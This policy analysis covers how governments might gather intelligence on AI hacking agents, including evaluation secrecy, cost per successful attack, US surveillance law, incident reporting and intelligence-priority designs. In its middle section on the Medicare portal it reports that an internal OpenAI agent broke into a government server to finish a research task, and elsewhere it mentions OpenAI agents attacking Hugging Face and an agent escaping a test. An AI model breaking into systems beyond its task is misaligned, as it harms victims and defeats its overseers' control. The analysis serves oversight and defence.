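The HACCA researchers want governments to keep the procedures for realistic hacking tests private, or share them only with cleared people, so that developers do not train models against them. Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. The US government has moved partly in this direction. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' abilities.

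The best argument for publishing research is that it helps defenders. After Zero Energy, the NCSC urged British organisations to revisit risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, fix flaws within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot monitor. A water company's managers are more likely to pay for that if they can read the result behind the advice. Outsiders can also check published work. Because AISI disclosed the router mistake and the absence of defenders, readers can judge how far the result applies to their own networks. If a government keeps its results secret, officials can exaggerate or play down a threat with much less risk that someone will notice.

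These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers' argument applies mainly to procedures and the benefits of openness come mainly from results. A government could keep the task files, solutions and scoring software private while publishing the scores, the number of runs, the budgets and any known faults. Published results help attackers somewhat by showing which model is best and what an attack costs. But serious attackers can learn this by testing the models themselves, and most defenders cannot easily run such tests.

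It is less clear how far classifying every government test would slow developers down, because Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI have been building their own tests of offensive skills, which developers could train against instead. Governments still have good reason to protect realistic tasks, which are expensive to build and soon lose their value once models have trained on them. They have little reason to withhold the scores for long, except where a result would expose an unfixed flaw.

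### What does a success cost?

Evaluators who publish a success rate often leave out what each attempt cost. A model that breaks in once in a hundred attempts looks harmless, but if an attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to succeed for about $100. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes that they also report the expected cost per success:

Expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

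Irregular gives two examples from its own tests. In one, a model exploited a badly used encryption scheme in 1.7 percent of runs, at $3.81 a run, so each success cost $224 on average. In the other, it moved through a network and exploited a known flaw in 4.16 percent of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

An unlucky attacker could spend much more than the average cost per success. To have a 90 percent chance of breaking the encryption scheme, an attacker would need about 135 runs, which would cost a little over $500. The estimates may also be imprecise. The second example's figures would result from one success in 24 runs. If that is what happened, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1 to 21 percent, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Evaluators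 who report a cost should therefore also report the number of successes.

Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, April 2026) estimated that each full success by Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" cost about $2,900 to $3,500, because only three of its ten attempts had succeeded. Bowley put a human expert at $1,750 to $2,625, assuming 14 hours of work, and concluded that the human was cheaper. The newer version of the model succeeded six times in ten, which would halve his estimate to between $1,450 and $1,750 if each run cost the same. AISI now thinks a person would need about 20 hours, or $2,500 to $3,800 at Bowley's rates. Either change alone would undermine his conclusion.

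AISI estimated that a long range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help a lot if the cheaper model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. For a challenge that no model has solved, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $2 is much weaker evidence of inability than failure after $10,000.

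The measure suits criminals who attack many organisations and can tolerate failing at most of them. It is much less useful for a spy service trying to enter one ministry unnoticed, because a failed attempt could alert the ministry and close the route. For that kind of attack, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the price.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) criticise the usual focus on peak attacking ability under generous budgets, and compare attacking and defending agents by what each achieves for a given amount of money. The attacking agents solve hacking puzzles, while the defending agents investigate a recorded intrusion. Most of the extra money in an attack goes on the model's reasoning and on running commands, but defenders also have to pay to search logs and outside databases, which *Beyond Success Rate* includes in their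 costs. If those searches stay expensive while models get cheaper, the attacker's costs will fall faster than the defender's.

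## What can governments learn from AI companies in their own country?

American companies make most of the models that perform best at hacking in public tests. But US foreign intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on OpenAI just to find out how good its next model is, just as they are not allowed to spy on an American citizen out of curiosity. Most of what the US government knows about unreleased American models comes from companies that chose to share it.

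### Limits on collecting at home

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the basic rules. It treats a corporation founded in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Intelligence agencies may collect information about such persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also normally requires the government to persuade a judge that a target in the United States is a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping them for intelligence purposes.

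The National Security Agency (NSA) may still read what OpenAI publishes and accept what OpenAI agrees to hand over, because the order allows collection with consent. It may also learn about American models incidentally, for instance by intercepting a conversation between foreign officials about a model they have stolen. The resulting report would normally mask the company's name, and readers would have to request it.

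The FBI has broader powers inside the country, where it can investigate crimes and foreign spies and obtain warrants and subpoenas. It still needs a reason to open an investigation, and building a powerful model is not a crime.

Section 609 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would separate foreign from domestic intelligence more sharply. Under the National Security Act, "intelligence" now *includes* foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The bill would replace "includes" with "means", so that nothing else could qualify. It would also narrow "national intelligence", the term on which much of the Director's authority rests. The present definition covers threats to the United States from any source, weapons of mass destruction and any other matter bearing on national or homeland security. The new one would cover only "foreign threats to the United States, its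 people, property, or interests".

Today the Director could treat the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a matter bearing on homeland security. Under section 609 he would have to find a foreign threat in it, such as a hostile intelligence service that might copy the method. The section's definition would not by itself ban collection, and analysts could still compare foreign models with American ones. But the Director would have weaker grounds for tracking accidents at American laboratories.

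Section 609 would also confirm that the Director can share intelligence with federal agencies outside the intelligence community, which could help the Commerce Department's model testers. But Section 506 would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons, according to the committee's report. An AI company's account of its own accident is information about a US person, so another office in the department would probably have to house the threat-sharing centre that the AI Action Plan gave the department.

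The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the bill in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The two chambers would have to agree on a text.

### The lawful channels

| Channel | What a government can learn | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | What a model can do, often before release | Models the company does not submit, and who will use them |
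| Threat sharing | Which foreign groups misuse a company's models, and how | Misuse that the company does not notice, and attacks with other models |
| Voluntary incident reports | What went wrong with the company's own systems | Anything the company thinks too minor or embarrassing to report |
| Legal reporting duties | The same, by a deadline | Events below the legal threshold |
| Warrants and other court orders | Records of a particular suspect or account | Activity that nobody has yet found suspicious |

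In August 2024, the US testing institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, which let it test unreleased models on its simulated networks. Testers with this access learn much more about an American model than a spy could easily learn about a Chinese one. But the companies can withdraw, and they decide which version to submit. Testers might never see an internal research model that a company doesn't plan to sell, although a model of that kind carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

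Threat sharing produces something closer to ordinary foreign intelligence. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse disclosed that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships, according to Frudd, writing in The Epoch Times. It also described a Chinese-linked operation that used Claude to find Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. An intelligence service might have spent years trying to learn either fact from the other end. OpenAI has disclosed an Iran-based operation that used ChatGPT to invent Western journalists, one of whom wrote about Australia's role in the US–Iran war, as ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) noted. (ASPI is the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.)

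Legal duties to report are newer and have more gaps. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that broke into a website and hurt nobody would probably not count. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that accompanies the act suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

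Governments without a leading AI company in their own country have to seek information abroad. Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, told a parliamentary committee that it can apply for international production orders on national security grounds, and that these "may facilitate access to data from overseas artificial intelligence companies". This access is limited because Australia's agreement with the United States bars it from using such orders to target Americans. ASIO might obtain the chat records of a suspected foreign spy, but it could not use an order to investigate OpenAI itself.

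### The pilot programme in section 701

Section 701 of the senators' bill would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center run a three-year pilot programme to give AI companies intelligence about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. The NSA's director would have 180 days from enactment to set up the programme.

Suppose the NSA learns from an intercept that a foreign service is using a reseller's accounts to copy an American model's abilities. The intercept is secret, so an analyst would write a short summary that lists the reseller's servers but leaves out the source. The developer could then search its records and close the accounts. Under the draft, the center could send such a warning to one company or to several at once. The companies could use it only against malicious foreign activity and could not pass it to outsiders without permission.

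The senators define the threat information broadly. Besides copying, it covers foreign use of American models for hacking, influence campaigns, weapons design and surveillance, as well as break-ins at AI companies and sabotage of their training data. But participants must supply AI models or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a leading developer with no such contract would get no warnings, even though foreign hackers would have good reason to attack it. The draft also requires each participant to be "a United States citizen". This is an odd requirement for a company, and the drafters will presumably have to fix it.

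The government might not learn much from the pilot, because most of the information would go from the NSA to the companies. The senators expected companies to share some information too, since they would exempt it from public-records requests and preserve its protection as a trade secret. But they state that the section authorises no new collection on US persons, and nothing in it obliges a company to answer questions. The programme would not cover an accident caused by an American company's own agents unless a foreign actor were involved.

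Congress would also wait a long time to find out whether the pilot worked. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the NSA used all of its 180 days, the pilot would run until about the end of June 2030. The only required report would be due 90 days before it ended.

### A test-bed and a two-way exchange

Section 704 would have the same center open a test-bed to academic and private researchers at a subsidised price. Researchers could use it to test companies' models before release, if the companies agreed. Other federal agencies could pay to use it. The NSA could limit what researchers publish only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information.

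The test-bed could show the government what an American model can do before anyone can buy it. Companies may hesitate, however, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A developer could reasonably wonder whether the agency would keep a newly found weakness to itself. As an incentive, the senators' draft would require the NSA to share voluntary security guidance based on the tests. It would also require the NSA to use, where it can, computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 AI order, but that order has been revoked and some of the resources may no longer be available.

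The committee makes its most direct request for companies' information only in its August report. In it, the committee directs the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, and the FBI's head of counterintelligence to establish a joint strategy for "bidirectional information exchanges" with AI vendors. Officials would brief companies on foreign threats and ask them to share, voluntarily, what they had seen. The committee wants faster security clearances for leading AI vendors and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let someone without a clearance hear a particular secret.

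This could reach more people than the pilot because it covers cloud and other infrastructure providers, academics and non-profit researchers, whether or not they sell anything to the government. The FBI is also better suited than the NSA to dealing with American companies. But instructions in a committee report do not bind agencies as a statute does, and the committee set no deadline for this one. Like the pilot, it concerns foreign adversaries, so it would not cover a company's own accidents.

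Another provision, section 605, would create a fellowship that sends intelligence officers to work temporarily at technology companies. After a year at a laboratory, an officer might be much better at judging which of a foreign laboratory's claims are plausible.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

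Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

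Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days later. In Australian time the agent got in early on 19 June, which makes it 83. The delay had several parts:

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
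| OpenAI finds and records the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI sends an email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 11 to about 19 September | About 8 days |

The longest stage was the first, before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. It found the intrusion only when it went back through billions of evaluation and training runs. A law requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have removed most of the second stage, but Australia would still have waited up to 56 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first stage.

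The second stage is harder to excuse. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the intrusion did not come up. The company already knew about it, though Altman may not have. OpenAI finally wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, citing the BBC, reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that employees had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He conceded that this was a mistake.

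Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email. The officials best placed to understand the intrusion were therefore among the last to hear of it, which a deadline for companies would not have fixed.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training in real time and will notify victims before it fully understands what happened. He said these changes let the company tell New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours, which is a large improvement if one case is typical. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar break-ins to Australian government services and found none, but Australian officials had no independent way to check this.

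Another reason an intelligence analyst would have wanted the news in June is that nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. Tests such as Zero Energy measure what a model can do when told to attack, but in the Medicare intrusion the agent broke in to finish an ordinary research task.

### What the Australian inquiry recommended

Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the intrusion became public, and the committee gave Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reported that the committee also wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, to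 get early access to new models from companies that train frontier AI in Australia. That proposal would not cover a model trained only in the United States, even if its agents caused damage in Canberra.

The letter came from both main parties, but some dispute its independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported a senator's worry about interference and an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

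In November the committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. Laboratories that train abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes, which partly closes the gap in the October letter. The committee also wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents. To make companies less afraid of reporting, it would bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence.

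This is a reasonable bargain for a government that mainly wants to know what happened. Victims may think it too generous, and a company could try to protect damaging facts by disclosing them first. Much would depend on how easily a regulator could prove the same facts another way.

On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, under a new regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that, for now, companies alone decide whether to disclose such incidents. ASPI expects draft laws early in 2027.

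### Spies inside the companies

Foreign spies have another reason to infiltrate AI companies if governments rely on those companies for information. On 13 October 2026, US prosecutors and company officials announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI. Frudd reports that a court complaint accuses him of hiding a sophisticated recording device in an OpenAI office. The complaint describes a room where staff often held highly confidential meetings, including some about dealings with governments.

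These are allegations that a court has yet to decide, and an arrest does not show that Alfozan did what he is accused of or that he was working for a government. Clayton, the DNI, nevertheless said the incident "shows the lengths that people will go to" to catch up with American AI, and he may be right.

If the accusation is true, whoever received the recordings could have learned about government business as well as OpenAI's. Section 701 would give companies classified intelligence, which would make their meeting rooms more attractive targets. The section would let the NSA judge applicants by their ability to protect secrets, and another part of the bill would make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the country without authorisation.

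### Should the intelligence chief also run AI policy?

The best argument for having Clayton lead both the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force is foreign competition. He told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical capability and that the United States has to stay ahead of them. He also argued that AI amplifies existing risks to computer systems, including those used for water supplies and national defence. One official who sees both secret reports on foreign laboratories and what American companies say about their own models could compare the two, which few others in government can do. Companies might also find it easier to deal with one senior official than with a dozen agencies.

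Civil-liberties groups have long opposed mixing these roles. In 2012 and 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation fought CISPA, a cybersecurity bill, partly because it would have let companies pass customers' data to the NSA. Their objection applies here too, because a company that reports an incident to the policy office might hand over users' conversations with a chatbot, and the head of that office also coordinates the intelligence agencies. The restrictions on spying on Americans do little to protect information that a company shares voluntarily.

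Technology companies have a commercial reason to worry as well. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others campaigned together for limits on government surveillance, in part because they feared losing foreign customers. An Australian hospital choosing an AI supplier might now have similar doubts about a company that reports to America's intelligence chief. But OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the principle of mandatory reporting in Australia, so they may be less concerned about giving governments information than about who receives it.

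Clayton's public argument that America must be first could also distort the intelligence. His analysts have to judge how close America's rivals are, and they may find it awkward to tell him that a Chinese model is worse than he has said, or that an American restriction made no difference.

Under section 308 of the Senate's bill, which predates Clayton's second job, the Director would have "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Congress placed similar limits on the CIA in 1947. If the section became law, Clayton could recommend mandatory incident reports, but he would need a regulator or the Justice Department to enforce them. It is less clear whether leading a White House task force on domestic AI risks would count as an internal security function.

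Having the Director run AI policy seems to put a useful source of information at risk for a fairly small gain. He can already receive companies' information from the FBI or the testing institute without that role, and companies that distrust him can share less. A written rule on which company information the task force may pass to the intelligence agencies would reduce that distrust. ODNI's Civil Liberties Protection Officer is the obvious official to enforce it, but that officer works for the Director.

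## Should agentic AI and autonomous cyber operations have their own place among the priorities?

The researchers who coined the term HACCA have twice suggested a listing in the NIPF, each time in a single sentence. Their full study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published in March 2026, suggests that the United States could designate HACCAs "and agentic AI more broadly" as a collection priority. Their Just Security article suggests "HACCAs and adversarial use of agentic AI". Neither text explains the difference, proposes a rank, names the countries or groups to watch, or estimates the cost.

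### How wide should the listing be?

The two wordings would send collectors after different things. The table applies both of them, and a version limited to HACCAs, to five examples.

| Example | HACCAs only | HACCAs and adversarial use of agentic AI | HACCAs and agentic AI more broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers use a coding agent against thirty targets, as in the GTG-1002 campaign | No | Yes | Yes |
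| A criminal gang's agents run investment scams | No | Probably | Yes |
| A foreign laboratory trains a better coding agent, which nobody has yet used in an attack | No | No | Yes |
| An agent escapes from a test and attacks a company without orders | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A foreign tax office uses an agent to process refunds | No | No | Yes |

If the priorities listed only HACCAs, collectors would mostly look for foreign attempts to build one, because no public evidence shows that anybody has succeeded. The article's wording would also cover attacks that are already happening. Its use of "adversarial" is slightly unclear, though. The word could mean use by adversary governments or hostile use by anyone, and only the second meaning would include the gang.

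The study's broad wording has the advantage of letting collection start early, since a coding agent built this year may be developed into a hacking agent by next year. But software companies worldwide are building agents, and collectors could spend years on harmless ones. Many of those companies are American, so the limits on domestic collection would also restrict what agencies could do under this wording. In remarks attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's August report, five Republican senators wrote that the agencies must remain "laser-focused on foreign intelligence threats".

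As a middle course, which neither text proposes, governments could list the foreign development, acquisition or use of AI agents for cyber operations with little human direction. This would cover a laboratory that builds a hacking agent and a gang that buys one, but not a tax office that uses AI agents for administrative work.

A separate priority would still leave a gap when nobody knows whether an attack is foreign. A passage on terrorism in the committee's report offers a possible solution. The passage would stop the National Counterterrorism Center from spending money on analysis of threats with no foreign link, but still let it respond to an attack of unknown origin inside the United States and work out whether there is a foreign connection. With a similar exception for AI-run intrusions, intelligence agencies could have worked on the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI identified the agents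 as its own. After that, they would have had to leave it to criminal investigators.

### The case for a listing

Listing agentic AI and autonomous cyber operations as a separate priority would strengthen their claim on money and on resources such as linguists and interception time, but it would not guarantee any particular sum. Under ODNI's directive, a new topic would also get its own expert and code, so someone would be responsible for it and others could see how much work was going into it.

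Good sources also take a long time to develop. Suppose an agency needs three years to recruit someone in a foreign hacking unit and confirm that the person is reliable. If it starts in January 2027, it will have its source in January 2030, near the end of the researchers' rough range of 2028 to 2030 for the first feasible HACCA. If it waits for proof that a HACCA exists, it won't have the source until three years after that proof. Intercepts or open sources could produce something sooner, but a government cannot make up the lost time simply by spending more once the danger is obvious.

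A separate listing could help most with countries that currently rank low. A shortage of skilled operators has so far limited how many attacks such a state can run at once. The Just Security article cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which found that Russian hackers used up their prepared technical resources within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and turned to cruder methods. If agents can replace some skilled operators, a small hacking unit could become much more dangerous without hiring anyone, and an agency that judged it by its staff would miss the change.

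The subject also cuts across countries, so the analysts for each country could see one part of an operation and consider it minor.

An agent that nobody controls would be even harder to place in the NIPF matrix, because it would have no operator to pair with a topic. The researchers think early HACCAs are unlikely to escape control, which is a reason to give this scenario a small share of the collection effort for now.

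### What is a warning worth?

The researchers' own main argument is that how defenders should spend their money depends on when serious attacks will start. Defenders can pay for slow, thorough work, such as rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, or for ready-made tools that help sooner but less.

Suppose an electricity company is planning for the next eight years. Attacks would cost it $50 million a year once they began, and it can afford only one of two programmes. Rewriting its software would take five years and then prevent 80 percent of the losses. Installing ready-made tools would take one year and then prevent 40 percent.

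| | Savings from rewriting | Savings from ready-made tools | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks begin in year 2 | $120 million | $140 million | Tools |
| Attacks begin in year 6 | $120 million | $60 million | Rewriting |

If the two dates are equally likely, the company should rewrite its software, because that saves $120 million on average, compared with $100 million for the tools. If it knew the date in advance, it could choose the better option and save $130 million on average. A perfect warning is therefore worth $10 million.

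The benefit could be large across hundreds of companies. But real intelligence would be less reliable than this, so it would be worth less, and a company that never received it would not benefit at all.

### Do existing topics already cover it?

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as "a major subtheme" of the annual threat assessment published in March 2026. Agencies may already be reporting on AI hacking agents under existing priorities for cyber threats, China and emerging technology. President Trump's June order on foreign AI technologies is also broad enough to include these agents. A separate listing might therefore add little but paperwork. The same may have happened with ransomware, if the Director had already ranked it highly when Congress asked him to.

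Supporters of a separate priority can reply that the assessment is a poor guide to collection, and that a theme spread across several topics may have nobody in charge of it. Both points are fair, but neither shows that agencies have missed anything.

ODNI could find out whether a separate listing is needed with little effort, by having staff count last year's reports on hacking agents in the Library of National Intelligence and note which codes they carried. If there were plenty of reports and the same analysts had read them all, the existing topics would be working. The case for a listing would be much stronger if staff had to search by keyword to find the reports and no one had compared them.

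### What would have to give way?

Every new priority competes with the old ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants some technology and economic subjects in the top two tiers. In its August report, the Senate Intelligence Committee also asks for more work on scam centres and on China's plans for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. Each request is reasonable, but together they could give collectors a long list without making it clearer what to do first.

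The HACCA researchers' proposal would be more convincing if they named an existing priority that could move down. A new listing could also start at a modest rank. That would still give the subject a code and let the Director raise it quickly, and it would take much less away from other work than a place in the top tier.

### Will the definition last?

The vocabulary has changed once since the researchers published their study. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that President Trump's September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and required the administration to propose a federal definition of the new term. A topic called "agentic AI" could have needed a new name within months.

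Changes in the technology matter more. The researchers define a HACCA by comparison with a team of experienced human hackers, but such teams now use AI themselves, so the standard will rise. Hackers may also place small models on a victim's computers to choose which files to steal without contacting their operators. Google's threat researchers have reported early versions of this kind of malware. A definition based on large models running on remote servers could exclude such malware.

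Almost every serious intrusion may eventually involve an AI agent. A separate topic for agentic AI and autonomous cyber operations would then overlap almost entirely with the general cyber threats topic, and ODNI should probably merge the two.

These problems are manageable if officials define the subject by how little human direction an operation needs, whatever the model's size or name. They could also set a date, perhaps two years ahead, on which the listing ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it. The directive already provides for ending priorities. However, an expiry date may make managers hesitate to start a three-year recruitment for a two-year priority.

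### Would the findings reach defenders?

The researchers justify a separate listing largely by what defenders would gain. Secrecy seriously weakens this case, because an intelligence agency could learn exactly when an attack was likely and record this in a classified report that no electricity company could read.

The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests declassifying selected intelligence to expose foreign hacking. It also wants the CIA to have more freedom to advise American companies about their weaknesses. Britain already publishes forecasts that draw on classified intelligence, which shows that a government can release a useful judgement without revealing its source.

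The United States may also have a new channel for warnings. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton's task force will reach out to critical infrastructure providers. The public accounts don't mention any requirement that he use these contacts to pass on warnings.

Companies may also know more than intelligence agencies do. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign, and the Special Competitive Studies Project thinks commercial researchers are ahead of the agencies on several technology subjects. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about foreign spying. Closing that gap might produce more information per dollar than recruiting new sources.

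American developers will not notice when a foreign service runs an open-weight model on its own machines. This suggests that companies should report misuse of their models, while intelligence collectors concentrate on privately run models, hacking units and the people who sell software to those units. A priority listing that ignored this division would waste money collecting facts the companies already had.

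### Could a listing make rivalry worse?

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. If Congress then publicly demanded more spying on foreign AI agents, a rival government might conclude that the United States was preparing to attack those agents. It could hide its work more carefully or speed it up. This objection is an inference, as none of the main sources raises it against the proposal.

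The additional effect would probably be small. President Trump has already ordered collection on foreign AI in a public memorandum, and rival governments presumably assume that American agencies are watching. The Director could also add the subject to the secret matrix without announcing it.

The researchers worry that an agent could spread beyond its intended target and reach systems connected with nuclear weapons, which could cause a crisis before anyone has time to explain. An agency that understood the attacking state's agents would have a better chance of recognising such an accident, which could reduce the danger. However, the same knowledge would help the United States attack or copy those agents, so rivals would have some reason to doubt that the intelligence collection was defensive.

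### Five designs

A government that accepts the case for more collection still has to choose how to organise it. The ratings below are judgements based on the public rules. One of them also requires an assumption, because ODNI's directive does not specify whether a topic can have sub-items with their own codes.

| Design | Coverage | Speed | Cost | Accountability | Use to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
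| Separate topic | Widest | Slow to set up, then quick | Highest | Good, with its own code and expert | Depends on what officials release |
| Sub-item under cyber | Most attacks, fewer laboratories | Quick | Fairly low | Good if it has its own code | Fairly good |
| Requirements under each country | Good for high-ranking states only | Quick for those states | Low | Poor | Uneven |
| Temporary elevation | Same as the existing item | Fastest | High while it lasts | Has an end date, but little public record | Good in a crisis |
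| Public research without a listing | Released models and some attacks | Quick if testers have access | Low | Best | Good on capability, poor on particular threats |

A separate topic would make sense if the problem is large and lasting. Its expert could track an AI agent from its development to its use in an attack, without relying on the cyber expert to pay attention to it. But ODNI would have to find that expert, separate the subject from the existing cyber and technology topics, and move staff from other work. That is a lot of work for a category that might merge with cyber in a few years.

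If agentic AI and autonomous cyber operations were a sub-item under cyber, the people who already study intrusions would do most of the work. They know the hacking groups and have contacts among defenders, but they may be less interested in a laboratory that has not carried out an attack, so somebody else would have to follow unreleased models. The cyber topic's expert might also treat the sub-item as a passing fashion.

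Writing requirements under each country would be the easiest change, and for China it might be enough. It would work badly for criminals who move between countries, and for states that rank so low that few collectors are available to answer a new question.

A temporary elevation is useful after an attack, but few new human sources would be ready within the 180 days it lasts. The Director can raise only an existing item, so ODNI has a good reason to create a sub-item before an emergency.

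Public research could go further than testing released models. The HACCA researchers suggest decoy computers that detect whether an intruder is an AI agent. A university could run hundreds of them and publish the results, which would give defenders evidence of real attacks without espionage. But a careful state trying to enter one ministry would have no reason to touch the decoys.

Congress could also pay for better use of public and commercial information without changing the NIPF. The House bill described by Vance would strengthen open-source work and government-wide sharing of information about AI threats.

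A coded sub-item under cyber looks like the best choice for now. It requires few resources, ODNI could count the resulting reports, and the Director could raise, expand or remove it later. Public research should also continue, to measure what released models can do. If most of the useful reports concerned laboratories and sellers of AI tools, a separate topic would make more sense.

### How could Congress check?

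Any of the four designs that use the NIPF could be adopted without changing anything in practice. The Senate committee's request on cislunar space offers a better way to test for real change than simply asking for a priority. It would require the Director to assess the agencies' current ability to collect on China's plans, produce a plan to improve staffing and collection, and list the funding needed in each of five years. A similar request on AI-run cyber operations would show whether the agencies had committed people and money, even if most of the answer was classified.

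The public part could follow the committee's treatment of scam networks. Section 607 of the Senate bill would require a public report identifying the American communications and financial companies whose services the networks use. An AI version could identify the cloud companies and model providers that attackers rely on. In its August report, the committee also asks for a discussion of gaps in collection. For AI agents, officials would probably put the most revealing gaps in a classified annex, because a hostile hacking unit could use the list to learn what intelligence agencies weren't monitoring.

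Such a report would take time to write, and it could be out of date before publication because the subject moves quickly. A short yearly update on the same few questions would be more useful than one long document.

### An invented case

Marland is an imaginary middle-ranking state with a small hacking unit. American analysts have never seen the unit run more than two intrusions at once, and Marland ranks low on most subjects in the US matrix.

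In February 2027, ten freight companies in four countries find intruders in their networks within a week. At one American company, the intruder tries 14 different ways into a server in 40 minutes, changing its approach after each failure. All ten companies have recently stopped carrying Marland's steel because of sanctions.

The agencies already have two relevant reports. In October, they intercepted a complaint from a Marland defence official about a large bill for computing time in another country. In November, an ally reported that a criminal was selling software that turns an open-weight model into a hacking agent. One of the four buyers had paid from Marland. A third clue is public, but nobody has noticed it. A Marland professor who studies teams of AI agents has moved to the defence ministry.

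Here is how the same evidence might fare under two of the designs:

| | Requirements under each country | Sub-item under cyber |
|---|---|---|
| October intercept | Analysts file it under Marland's military spending | Analysts file it the same way, but find it when they search in February |
| November sale | Analysts file it under organised crime | It carries the code for AI-run operations |
| Professor's move | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
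| First suspect | A larger state | Marland, with low confidence |
| Useful warning to other freight companies | Week six | Day three |

Under the country design, officials have written requirements on AI agents for four major adversaries but not for Marland. The two analysts who cover all of Marland doubt that its hacking unit could attack ten companies at once, so they suspect a larger state with a grievance about shipping. Five weeks pass before someone working on organised crime mentions the sale.

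With the sub-item in place, an analyst has followed the sale since November because it involved a hacking agent, regardless of who bought it. She compares the software's known behaviour with the freight company's records and finds a partial match. By the third day, her agency can send other freight companies a description of what to look for, without naming Marland or the ally that supplied the report.

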